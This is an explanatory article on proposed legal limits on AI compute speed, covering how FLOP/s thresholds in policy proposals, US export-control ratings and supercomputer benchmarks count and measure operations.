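# Limits on calculations per second for AI systems: defining, counting and measuring the rate

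## What a limit on calculations per second would restrict

A limit on calculations per second is a legal ceiling on how fast the hardware behind an artificial intelligence (AI) system may compute. Since 2023, a US president, several research groups and at least one physicist have put such ceilings, or weaker obligations that apply from a given speed, into orders, draft treaties and policy papers. These measures are part of a wider approach called compute governance, in which governments regulate AI through the hardware it needs. Regulating hardware is attractive because advanced chips are expensive and only a handful of companies make them, whereas anyone can copy a program for almost nothing.

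Most rules of this kind are based on the total number of calculations used to build a system. A limit on speed restricts the number of calculations per second, and it can still apply after the developer has finished building the system.

### Operations, totals and speeds

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. AI hardware mostly handles numbers in floating-point form, a fixed-length version of scientific notation, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A count of FLOP is a total, like kilometres travelled, while FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is a speed, like kilometres per hour. People often confuse the two. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, uses "FLOPs" in one paragraph for both a data center's speed and the total computation that goes into a model.

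AI developers run these operations on specialised chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a unit in their draft treaty on one such chip, Nvidia's H100. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which each take up sixteen binary digits (other writers round this to 990 trillion). Scher and colleagues chose this unit because operations per second matter more for AI work than a chip's other properties, such as its memory, and because the H100 was already a common reference point. A cluster is a group of chips connected so that they can work on one task.

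Clusters do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, a developer feeds data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. This takes weeks or months for the largest models. In inference, someone runs the finished model to produce answers, images or actions. Training gets most of the legal attention, but the International Telecommunication Union reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that inference uses most computing resources, because users send millions of requests a day.

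Speed and total are linked by simple multiplication:

total operations = operations per second × seconds

A cluster that sustains 10^20 FLOP/s for 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, performs 10^27 FLOP. A cluster a hundred times slower needs almost 32 years to do the same. A speed limit therefore caps the total that anyone can reach by a given date, but not the total they can reach eventually. A limit on the total leaves the operator free to calculate as fast as the hardware permits until reaching it.

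### Why limit speed as well as training

Suppose a law prohibits training runs above 10^27 FLOP, and a company complies by training a model with half that amount. The company may then run the model on a thousand chips or a million, since neither changes the training total. The law therefore doesn't limit how fast the model works or how many tasks it carries out at once.

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, argues that governments should stop the development of AI systems that outclass humans across the board. It proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and operate AI, so that it becomes neither too powerful nor too fast. Aguirre worries that a superintelligent system could operate hundreds of times faster than people, leaving them little chance of supervising it.

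A cap on total calculations per second limits the product of how fast each copy of a model works and how many copies run. An operator with 10^20 FLOP/s can run a few copies very fast or an enormous number at an ordinary pace. If each answer takes 10^15 operations, the cluster can produce at most 100,000 answers a second, however the operator divides the work. Except at the extreme, the cap does not limit the speed or the number of copies separately, so someone worried only about a single very fast system would need a narrower rule.

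A second argument for looking past training totals is that capability increasingly comes from running the model. Developers can have a model reason at greater length before it answers, or sample many answers and keep the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the training thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in the former US executive order do not account for this. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation at inference. The hundredfold difference illustrates the mechanism and is not a measured result.

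It is unclear how much this helps the case for a speed limit, because the extra capability in Ansari's example comes from the amount of calculation behind an answer. An operator under a speed limit can still do that calculation, only more slowly. The delay may matter a great deal for a stock-trading program or a cyberattack, but it may not for a week-long research problem. Aguirre's proposal addresses this with a 10^27 cap on all the computation that goes into an output, in addition to the speed cap.

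Fast hardware for running models now also helps developers build new ones. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, makes this point about an Nvidia chip that was optimised for inference and that US export controls mostly exempted. Developers use such chips to generate artificial training data and to carry out reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model produces many attempts and learns from their scores.

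Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a speed threshold for a different reason. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors can enforce that limit in the facilities they monitor. To guard against secret training elsewhere, the treaty prohibits unmonitored clusters faster than 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues think this would make an illegal run on unmonitored hardware "infeasibly slow".

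The arithmetic mostly supports them. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s and need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At half speed, the efficiency assumed in the treaty's estimates of training costs, they need four. The limit gives less protection for models that already exist. The treaty prohibits further training of these models above 10^23 FLOP, and the same sixteen chips reach that total in 73 days at full speed, or about five months at half speed. That may or may not be long enough for someone to notice the violation.

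*Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) lists "the size and speed of inference and training compute" among the claims about one party that another might need to check.

### The thresholds so far

Exceeding some of the proposed thresholds would be illegal, while exceeding others would be allowed if the operator gets a licence, accepts monitoring or files a report. The table separates these cases. Its last column gives the time that hardware running constantly at a scheme's speed threshold would take to reach that scheme's limit on total training computation. This is the total limit divided by the speed threshold, using the prohibition where there is one.

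| Scheme | Prohibited above | Licence, monitoring or report above | Same speeds in H100-equivalents | Time to reach the scheme's training total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, proposal | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s (report; closer verification of clusters) | 101,000 and 1,000 | 116 days (10^27 FLOP) |
| *A Narrow Path*, proposal | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s (licence) | 10,100 and 101 | 3.2 years (10^27 FLOP) |
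| Scher and colleagues, draft treaty | none | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s (monitoring) | 16 | 2 years (10^24 FLOP) |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked January 2025 | none | 10^20 operations per second (report) | 101,000 | 12 days (10^26 FLOP) |

In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes that countries hosting AI systems forbid running them above 10^20 FLOP/s. Operators would have to report the speed of models running at 10^18 FLOP/s or more. The essay's *Appendixes* would also require a high-speed cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s to get regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Under his liability scheme, developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would answer for any harm regardless of fault, unless they showed that their systems stay at least ten times below the caps.

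*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and co-authors, is a plan to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. Its speed thresholds are ten times lower than Aguirre's, but its training totals are the same, according to a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). If the plan's prohibition covers the hardware used for training, a developer at the speed cap would need at least three years to finish the largest permitted run, so the speed limit would restrict training long before the total did. In Aguirre's scheme, a cluster at the cap could finish the largest run in four months, so his speed limit would mainly restrict what happens after training.

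Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report any single data center with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, but it did not prohibit such data centers. Fenwick notes that in one part of the order, a training total of 10^26 operations counted only if the developer reached it on a cluster of that speed. California's bill SB 1047 copied both figures, but the governor vetoed it. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, ending the only threshold in the table that had ever had legal force.

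Koopmanschap and Barten, writing for the Existential Risk Observatory, reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four give compute thresholds, and three of those include a speed. The fourth, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), describes FLOP per second as a measure of a cluster's capacity for large-scale training but bases its prohibition on total compute alone, at 10^25 FLOP. A more recent proposal would ban the construction of new data centers in the United States, which would restrict hardware without specifying a speed. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI reject it in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, arguing that it does not address the danger directly and would still leave room to build dangerous AI.

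### How much hardware this is

Reaching Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would take about 101,000 H100s, at 989 trillion operations per second each. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of sixteen H100s at roughly $500,000, so the chips alone would cost a little over $3 billion. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, so the cluster would be a very large industrial site drawing about 100 megawatts. They also cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and the cluster would contain about half a percent of that number.

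The lower thresholds correspond to much less hardware. *A Narrow Path* sets its licensing threshold at 10^17 FLOP/s, or about a hundred H100s, which fit in a twelve-metre shipping container. Scher and colleagues set theirs at sixteen H100s, which fit in two standard servers. They chose that number so that ordinary people would almost never cross it by accident, while anyone trying to train a large model in secret would have to spread the work over many separate small clusters.

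These equivalences will all change over time. Aguirre estimates that 10^18 FLOP/s takes about 1,000 H100s but only about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, worth some $5 million. He accepts that a fixed threshold catches smaller and smaller clusters as hardware improves and could end up catching single chips. Measuring in H100-equivalents does not prevent this, because the unit is fixed and each faster chip counts as more of them. His scheme lets an international agency raise or lower the cap. The draft treaty lets its technical director change the permitted cluster size immediately in an emergency, for thirty days.

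A hardware limit would not restrain everything that makes AI more capable. AI also improves through better methods, which get more out of the same number of operations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) treats limits on total operations and limits on hardware capacity as separate policies, and estimates how many past advances in AI methods researchers could have made under each. It concludes that such caps alone would probably not slow the discovery of better methods dramatically.

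### What the number leaves open

A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, like Aguirre's, is ambiguous unless it specifies whose computing power is added together. If a company in a country with this cap owns two data centers, each with 60,000 H100s, each data center has a peak rate of about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic. Each is under the cap, but together they exceed it, so whether the company complies depends on whether the cap applies to each data center or to the company's total.

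Each site has a maximum speed of about 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, which is well below the limit. But an H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, so if 8-bit operations count in full, each site exceeds the limit on its own. The law therefore has to specify which operations count and whether operations on shorter numbers count for less.

The limit also has to specify whether it applies to the chips' theoretical maximum speed or the speed at which they actually run. Chips rarely reach their maximum. If these run at 40 percent of it, the two sites together perform about 4.7 × 10^19 operations per second, less than half the cap. Aguirre's text uses both measures. His prohibition applies to the actual rate of computation behind a model's outputs, but his verification duty applies to the rate a cluster is capable of.

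The company might run one model that serves customers from both sites, or each site might host a different model that passes its results to the other. Whether this counts as one AI system or two depends on where the law draws the system boundary. The law also needs a separate aggregation rule for when to add up the speeds of different machines. If the two sites are counted together at their theoretical maximum, they come to 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and the company is breaking the law.

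A limit on calculations per second needs to specify the period over which the rate is averaged. Because demand rises and falls, a system that averages half the limit over a month may exceed it for ten minutes every afternoon. The company running it would comply if the rate were averaged over a month, but would break the law every day if it were averaged over a minute.

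## Deciding what counts as one calculation

On its specification page for the H100, Nvidia lists eight speeds for one chip, from 34 trillion operations per second to 3,958 trillion. A cap of 10^20 operations per second would allow nearly 3 million of these chips at the lowest figure and about 25,300 at the highest. All eight figures are correct, but they differ in the number of bits in each value, the part of the chip that does the work and whether Nvidia counts multiplications that the chip skips. A law that gives only the numerical cap doesn't specify which figure to use. It also doesn't specify how to count operations, and even the simplest piece of arithmetic can be counted in two ways.

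### One operation or two

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Engineers call this a multiply-accumulate and write it as D = A × B + C. One could reasonably count it as one operation, because a chip can do it in a single step, or as two, because it combines a multiplication and an addition.

Chip makers count a multiplication followed by an addition as two calculations. If a law counted the pair as one, every speed on Nvidia's page would halve, and Aguirre's cap of 10^20 calculations per second would allow 202,000 H100s at 16 bits instead of 101,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the US agency that runs export controls, adopted the chip makers' convention in its rule on AI chips after its first such rule, from October 2022, limited "operations" without defining them. A commenter had objected that the industry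 had no consistent definition, and the bureau conceded that its measure was ambiguous.

Counting each instruction as one calculation would not help, because the amount of arithmetic in an instruction can vary. Nvidia's chips do most of their AI work in Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply and add small grids of numbers. Nvidia's article on its Blackwell Ultra chip says that a Tensor Core handles such a grid in one instruction. A maker could therefore double a chip's speed by using larger grids, without changing its instruction count.

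### Integers and floating-point numbers

A limit in FLOP/s, read literally, does not count arithmetic on integers (whole numbers). This would be a serious gap on the H100, because the chip processes 8-bit integers at the same rate as 8-bit floating-point numbers. An operator could convert a model to integer arithmetic, run it at full speed and report a rate of zero FLOP/s.

Nvidia has since moved away from integers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, the 8-bit integer speed fell from 4.5 quadrillion operations per second on the Blackwell B200 to 0.3 quadrillion on Blackwell Ultra, while the 4-bit floating-point speed rose from 10 quadrillion to 15. The gap would matter less on the newest Nvidia chips. But other makers may choose differently, and a drafter can easily count both kinds of number, as the US export rule does.

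### Shorter numbers and skipped zeros

Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers. AI models can work with much less precise ones, and their developers have moved from 32 bits to 16, then 8 and now 4. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and data traffic, so a chip can process more of them at once.

Nvidia's page lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice the 989 trillion that most policy papers use. The higher figure assumes sparsity. If a developer sets half of a model's weights to zero in a regular pattern, the chip can skip the multiplications by zero and finish in half the time. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. In a footnote to its H100 datasheet, Nvidia (2024) explains that the speeds are shown "with sparsity" and are half as high without it. The lower figure is called the dense rate.

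The figure of 101,000 H100s for 10^20 operations per second assumes the dense 16-bit rate. At the dense 8-bit rate it takes 50,500, and at the sparse 8-bit rate 25,300. It would take about 120,000 H100 NVLs, a slower version of the chip for ordinary servers, at 16 bits.

The dense rate is the better choice for a limit on calculations, since a skipped multiplication isn't a calculation. An operator who has pruned a model to fit the sparsity pattern may get answers nearly twice as fast as the dense rate indicates, but the sparse rate would overstate the speed of every unpruned model.

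These conventions are easy to mix by accident. Aguirre estimates that 10^18 FLOP/s takes 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s, which makes the newer chip ten times as fast. The H100 figure matches that chip's dense 16-bit rate, but the B200 figure implies 10 quadrillion operations per second per chip, which is Blackwell's dense 4-bit rate or its sparse 8-bit rate. If both chips run dense 8-bit arithmetic, the B200 is only about 2.5 times as fast, and the counts are roughly 500 H100s and 200 B200s. Tom's Hardware seems to have made a similar mistake. Its table shows 8-bit floating-point speed more than doubling from Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra, but Nvidia lists the same 5 quadrillion dense and 10 quadrillion sparse operations per second for both.

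### Which parts of the chip count

Besides its Tensor Cores, an H100 has ordinary cores for general calculations, and Nvidia rates the two separately. At 64 bits the ordinary cores reach 34 trillion operations per second and the Tensor Cores 67 trillion. A law that counted only the ordinary cores would miss nearly all of the chip's capacity for AI.

Blackwell Ultra also has special function units that calculate exponentials, which AI models use to weight the parts of a long text. Nvidia rates these units in exponentials per second and excludes them from its FLOPS figures. Their 10.7 trillion exponentials per second would add less than 0.1% to the chip's 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, so a regulator could leave them out with little effect on the total. However, the count would then not reflect that Nvidia had doubled the speed of a step that can slow down the whole model.

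It is harder to decide whether to count parts that the maker has switched off. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, describes how Intel disabled a set of vector instructions on one of its processors, first through low-level software and later by physically cutting off the circuit. Other software might re-enable a unit that was disabled only through software, so a cautious regulator would count that unit but not one that had been physically cut off.

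### The US formula

The Bureau of Industry and Security settled most of these questions in 2023 with a rating called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

The 2 is there because a multiply-accumulate conventionally counts as two operations. The speed is the highest theoretical dense rate, which the bureau assumes is the highest figure the maker advertises. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. Tensor Cores often multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits, in which case the bit length is 16. If a chip supports several formats, the exporter calculates the TPP for each and uses the highest.

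For the H100, the 16-bit rate gives 990 × 16 = 15,840 and the 8-bit rate gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The small difference is due to rounding. The agreement holds for three of the chip's Tensor Core formats but breaks down at 64 bits:

| H100 Tensor Core format | Dense rate (trillion operations per second) | Rate × bit length |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | 4,288 |
| TF32 (takes up 32 bits in memory) | 494.5 | 15,824 |
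| 16-bit | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| 8-bit, floating-point or integer | 1,979 | 15,832 |

Nvidia designed the chip to run twice as fast each time the numbers halve in length, so the weighting cancels out from 32 bits down to 8, but chips don't have to scale this way.

The formula also requires exporters to add up the TPP of every processing unit on the chip, but the bureau does not explain in its technical notes whether ordinary cores and Tensor Cores are separate units. If they are, the H100's ordinary cores would add 67 × 32 = 2,144 to its TPP, or about 14 percent. When a maker advertises a chip's speed, CSET, which has rated more than 900 AI chip products, multiplies that speed by the bit length.

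### Why the 2022 criteria failed

The 2022 rule already multiplied operations by bit length, with a threshold of 4,800. But it applied only to chips that also exchanged data with other chips above a certain rate. Makers could therefore avoid the rule by slowing the connections, while keeping most of the chip's arithmetic speed. CSET reports that chip designers disabled interconnect channels and cores to make versions for China, including Nvidia's A800 and H800. The bureau concluded that some chips the rule didn't cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did.

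In 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped the connection test from its main export control, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. This closed one gap but drew attention to another, which was that a design could be split into smaller chips. If Nvidia divided the H100's design into five, each chip would have a TPP of about 3,170, well under the threshold, and a customer could buy five times as many.

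The bureau responded with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The H100's silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. Dividing the design into five chips would leave the density unchanged, because speed and area would shrink together. Under the 2023 rule, a data-center chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density was at least 5.92, so all five small chips would need one. A second tier with lighter requirements covered less dense chips. The area includes only silicon with advanced, non-planar transistors, so a maker cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older transistors.

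Chip makers can still get around the rule. If an H100 were split into ten chips, each would have a TPP of 1,583 and fall outside the rule, although the customer would have to connect ten times as many chips. A maker can also make a chip larger without making it faster. A chip with a TPP just below 2,400 falls outside both tiers if its area exceeds 750 square millimetres, nearly the size of an H100. Such a chip would be expensive for its speed, but a customer with no alternative may buy it.

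Performance density makes sense in a rule that applies to one chip at a time. It is much less necessary in a limit on a whole cluster, because dividing the same computing power among smaller chips doesn't change the total.

### Chips that break the pattern

The original Blackwell chip performs 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second or 10 quadrillion 4-bit operations, so its TPP is 40,000 either way. For Blackwell Ultra, Nvidia raised the 4-bit rate to 15 quadrillion and left the 8-bit rate unchanged. That gives 40,000 at 8 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits, and the higher value counts. Blackwell Ultra's TPP is therefore 50 percent higher than the original chip's, even though it does 8-bit arithmetic no faster.

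Regulators can no longer assume that a chip's sparse rate is twice its dense rate either. Blackwell Ultra's sparse 4-bit rate is 20 quadrillion operations per second, only a third more than its dense rate. Nvidia also gives two 4-bit ratings for the DGX B300, a server with eight of these chips, of 144 and 108 quadrillion operations per second. If the lower figure is the dense one, each chip reaches 13.5 quadrillion and has a TPP of 54,000. The rule uses the highest figure in the maker's literature, which favours 60,000, but an exporter of this server might argue for 54,000.

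Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, departs further from the pattern. Nvidia lists 4 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits and 17.5 quadrillion at 8 bits, so halving the length of the numbers makes the chip more than four times as fast. After weighting, these figures come to 64,000 and 140,000. At 4 bits, Nvidia lists 35 quadrillion for training and 50 quadrillion for inference, or 140,000 and 200,000 after weighting. Glenn Lockwood, who publishes technical notes on data-center hardware, labels the higher figure as sparse. If he is right, the rule excludes it and Rubin's TPP is 140,000. If the figure is dense, the TPP is 200,000. The difference of 60,000 is almost four times the TPP of an H100.

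The table shows how many chips it takes to reach a cap of 10^20 operations per second under three ways of counting. For the weighted count, the cap is 10^20 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or their equivalent in TPP. The table uses Rubin's lower 4-bit figure and Nvidia's figure of 15 quadrillion operations per second for Blackwell Ultra.

| Way of counting (dense rates) | H100 | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin |
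|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations | 50,500 | 20,000 | 5,700 |
| Operations in the chip's fastest format | 50,500 | 6,700 | 2,900 |
| Weighted by bit length, as in TPP | 101,000 | 26,700 | 11,400 |

A Rubin chip counts as nearly nine H100s under the first and third methods and almost eighteen under the second. If the law counts only 16-bit operations, it equals four.

### Where the unit breaks down

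All of this depends on a published speed, which makers rarely provide for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in every computer. CSET calculates the speed by multiplying the operations each core performs per clock cycle by the number of cores and the number of cycles per second. But CPUs have a normal clock speed and a higher "boost" speed, and the bureau has not specified which to use.

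The choice of clock speed can decide whether a rule applies. A hypothetical CPU with 64 cores that each perform 2,000 8-bit operations per cycle has a TPP of 2,048 at 2 billion cycles per second and 3,072 at 3 billion. The first is below the US rule's threshold of 2,400 and the second is above it. CSET uses the all-core boost speed where the manufacturer gives one. By its calculations, 13 of Intel's data-center CPUs seem to fall in the lighter tier, though the bureau probably never meant to control CPUs.

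Programmable chips are even harder to rate because the customer decides how to arrange their circuits. A commenter told the bureau that these chips have no inherent calculation speed. The bureau considered writing a practical guide for such cases but chose to simplify the formula instead.

The 2022 rule also covered "bit-manipulation operations, and/or bitwise operations", which the same consultation showed to be very broad, since a network router might qualify. The 2023 formula counts only multiply-accumulates, so a chip that works mainly by other means could score far too low. For example, if a model's weights are all −1, 0 or 1, a chip can replace every multiplication with an addition, a subtraction or no operation. A chip built for such models might run them very fast but have almost no multiply-accumulate rate to declare.

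Emulation causes a different problem, because the hardware does one kind of arithmetic and the user gets another. A programmer can split each 64-bit number into short pieces, multiply the pieces in pairs and add up the results. With seven pieces per number, one 64-bit multiplication may take up to 49 short ones. The specification table in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* gives Rubin 33 trillion ordinary 64-bit operations per second but 200 trillion for 64-bit matrix multiplication, probably because of emulation. An inspector might record 33 trillion, 200 trillion or the much larger number of short multiplications. The choice hardly affects TPP, because Rubin's short formats produce the highest score anyway, but it would matter for any limit that counts only 64-bit operations.

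Analogue chips have no obvious count of calculations. They represent numbers as voltages or currents instead of digits. The current through a resistor equals the voltage multiplied by the resistor's conductance, and joining wires adds their currents, so thousands of multiply-accumulates can happen in one physical event, on values that have no bit length. The US rule covers only chips with "digital processing units", so a purely analogue chip falls outside it. A regulator could count the digital operations needed to produce the same output, but it would first have to decide how accurate the analogue output is, which may vary with temperature and from chip to chip.

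The Bureau of Industry and Security has a fallback for digital chips whose speed no reliable source has confirmed. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a factory to presume that an advanced chip is above the threshold unless a designer the bureau trusts attests to its TPP. The presumption can also be overcome if the factory or an approved packaging company shows that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100. The number of transistors is easier to estimate than the number of operations and does not depend on the style of arithmetic, but it is a crude guide to speed.

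### China's 197 exaFLOPS

In October 2023, a news report put China's total computing power at 197 exaFLOPS, or 1.97 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Eadline (2023), in *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word*, pointed out that this was 38 times the combined speed of the 500 machines on the June 2023 Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which was 5.24 exaFLOPS. China would have needed more than 18,000 machines of that list's average speed to reach the reported total.

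The Top500 counts 64-bit operations, and the report on China did not give a precision. A difference in precision alone could account for most or all of the gap. An H100's dense 16-bit rate is about 15 times its 64-bit rate, and its sparse 8-bit rate is 59 times its 64-bit rate. A total of 197 exaFLOPS could therefore mean 50,000 H100s if it counts sparse 8-bit operations, or nearly 3 million if it counts 64-bit operations.

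The Chinese figure is also hard to compare with the Top500 because the list records the speed that each machine achieved in a test, while the figure was probably a sum of theoretical speeds. China had also stopped submitting its newer supercomputers to the list, and large cloud companies often don't submit theirs. Addison Snell, an analyst whom Eadline consulted, thought the Chinese figure mostly reflected such companies. He estimated that China might spend $20 billion a year on data centers, which would buy about 50 exaFLOPS at $400 million per exaFLOPS. On that basis, Eadline found the original number more believable.

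The figure may well have been accurate for the precision it used, but nobody could compare it with other figures because it did not state that precision. If a government declared its capacity under a treaty in the same way, inspectors would know that capacity only to within a sixtyfold range. The speed threshold in Executive Order 14110 did not specify a precision either.

### Raw counts or weighted counts

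A raw count treats every operation alike. It is easy to explain and adequate where the threshold is so low that exactness hardly matters. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses a raw count for a broad category of lesser chips, which starts at 8 trillion operations per second, regardless of bit length. An H100 performs more than a hundred times that many at 16 bits.

For a high threshold, a raw count needs a stated number format, and any choice of format creates an incentive. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a threshold of sixteen H100s. If inspectors measured computing power only at 16 bits, three Rubin chips would stay below that threshold, even though they match more than 26 H100s at 8 bits. A chip maker could even remove almost all 16-bit arithmetic from a chip. Counting whichever format is fastest prevents this, but it makes a switch to shorter numbers look like a large increase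 in computing power. By that count, Blackwell Ultra is 7.5 times as fast as an H100, although it is only 2.5 times as fast at 8 bits.

TPP covers all formats, and a maker can lower the score by weakening a format only if that format produces the highest value. It is the best available unit for rating hardware before anyone switches it on.

TPP's weights are a convention, and they may be wrong for the work a speed limit is meant to restrain. Nvidia claims that its 4-bit format is nearly as accurate as 8-bit arithmetic for inference, often within 1 percent. This is a manufacturer's claim about its own product, but if it holds, a 4-bit operation is worth almost as much as an 8-bit one to someone running a model, and TPP gives it half the weight. An operator who moves from 8 bits to 4 on Blackwell Ultra can triple the number of operations per second, while the weighted rate rises by only half.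 The raw count would then be the more accurate measure for a cap on how much work a model does per second.

Even the bit length is debatable. Nvidia's 4-bit format attaches an 8-bit scaling factor to every sixteen numbers, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average. Using 4.5 bits instead of 4 would raise Blackwell Ultra's TPP from 60,000 to 67,500.

A weighted speed limit also counts operations differently from the training limits that usually accompany it. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 and the executive order's 10^26 are raw totals, in which a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. An operator running at the weighted speed limit could therefore reach a raw training limit four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A law with both limits has to weight both or neither, because speed multiplied by time gives the total only when both count operations the same way.

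## Choosing between peak, benchmarked and achieved speed

TPP is based on a chip's peak rate, the theoretical maximum in its specifications. A limit could instead use a benchmarked rate, measured by timing the hardware on a fixed task. Or it could use the achieved rate, the speed at which the hardware performs operations while doing its owner's work. For a single H100, the peak rate can be about 300 times the achieved rate.

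### Peak rates

An official can work out a cluster's peak rate from a specification sheet and a purchase order, without running a test. The result doesn't depend on the operator's software or skill. A cluster can't run faster than its peak rate, so an operator whose peak is below the cap cannot exceed the cap. The US export rule, Executive Order 14110 and the draft treaty's H100-equivalents all use peak rates.

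Peak speed is a ceiling only if it is calculated from the processor's boost speed, where it has one. The Top500 list uses the advertised clock speed instead, according to a note in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), so some processors could exceed their listed peak.

The peak rate also leaves out everything that delays the arithmetic, such as fetching numbers from memory and waiting for results from other chips. Ten thousand H100s have the same combined peak whether they work together in one data center or sit uninstalled in a warehouse.

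### Linpack, HPL-MxP and MLPerf

The Top500 ranks machines by a benchmark called High Performance Linpack, which solves a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. For n equations, the standard method takes about (2/3)n³ operations, so the score is:

Linpack rate ≈ (2/3)n³ ÷ seconds

Lockwood's page *El Capitan* reports that the El Capitan supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory scored 1.742 exaFLOPS on the Linpack benchmark in November 2024. The run took 6,306 seconds and so performed about 1.1 × 10^22 operations, enough to solve a system of about 25 million linear equations. Most of Linpack's work is matrix multiplication, as it is in AI, and the machine uses each number many times after fetching it from memory. Linpack therefore gets closer to the peak rate than most programs do.

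Linpack misses most of an AI chip's capacity, because AI models use shorter numbers than Linpack does. A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, is meant to include that capacity. The machine first finds a rough solution with low-precision numbers, then refines it with 64-bit arithmetic until it is as accurate as Linpack requires (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025, *HPL-MxP Benchmark*). The rules published under the benchmark's former name, HPL-AI, invalidate a run that needs more than 50 rounds of refinement.

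The score is the number of operations that Linpack would have needed, divided by the total time, including time spent on refinement. The extra operations used in refinement are not counted. Dongarra and Luszczek point out that the result is not "the traditional flop/s". It is closer to the speed a purely 64-bit machine would need to finish in the same time. If an entrant used 8-bit numbers for the first stage, the score could roughly double for an equally accurate answer. The rules now require at least 16 bits.

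The table compares four supercomputers. The peak and Linpack figures come from the June 2026 TOP500 list, and the HPL-MxP scores come from its announcement (TOP500, 2026). ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports no change in the performance of the top ten machines on the November list.

| Machine | 64-bit peak (exaFLOPS) | Linpack (exaFLOPS) | Linpack as share of peak | HPL-MxP (exaFLOPS) |
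|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2.74 | 2.20 | 80% | 7.92 |
| El Capitan, US | 2.82 | 1.81 | 64% | 16.7 |
| Frontier, US | 2.06 | 1.35 | 66% | 11.4 |
| Aurora, US | 1.98 | 1.01 | 51% | 11.6 |

Linpack speed is lower than peak partly because thousands of chips have to exchange results. The problem also shrinks as the machine solves it, leaving less work to share among the chips near the end.

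El Capitan's HPL-MxP score is almost six times its 64-bit peak because most of the arithmetic uses shorter numbers. The machine has 44,544 AMD chips, each rated by AMD at about 981 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Its 16-bit peak is therefore about 43.7 exaFLOPS, and the HPL-MxP score is 38 percent of that. LineShine gains much less from shorter numbers. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026) attributes this largely to LineShine's design, which uses only CPUs and no AI accelerators.

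The choice of measure would determine which country had to shut down a machine. A cap of 2.8 exaFLOPS on 64-bit peak would prohibit El Capitan and permit LineShine, while a cap of 2 exaFLOPS on Linpack would do the opposite. A cap of 10 exaFLOPS on HPL-MxP would prohibit all three American machines and permit LineShine.

Other tasks give much lower speeds. The HPCG benchmark imitates programs that move a lot of data for each calculation. El Capitan reaches 17.4 petaFLOPS (0.0174 exaFLOPS) on it, or 0.6 percent of its 64-bit peak. Japan's older Fugaku has less than a fifth of El Capitan's peak but reaches 16 petaFLOPS. HPCG may be closer than Linpack to ordinary scientific work. According to *Scaling the memory wall using mixed-precision* (2025), memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write data, limits most scientific simulations.

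MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses actual AI models. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a given quality. Its inference tests measure how many requests a system can answer, in some cases within a maximum response time. Neither gives a speed in FLOP/s, though a regulator could estimate one by dividing the operations the model needs by the time taken.

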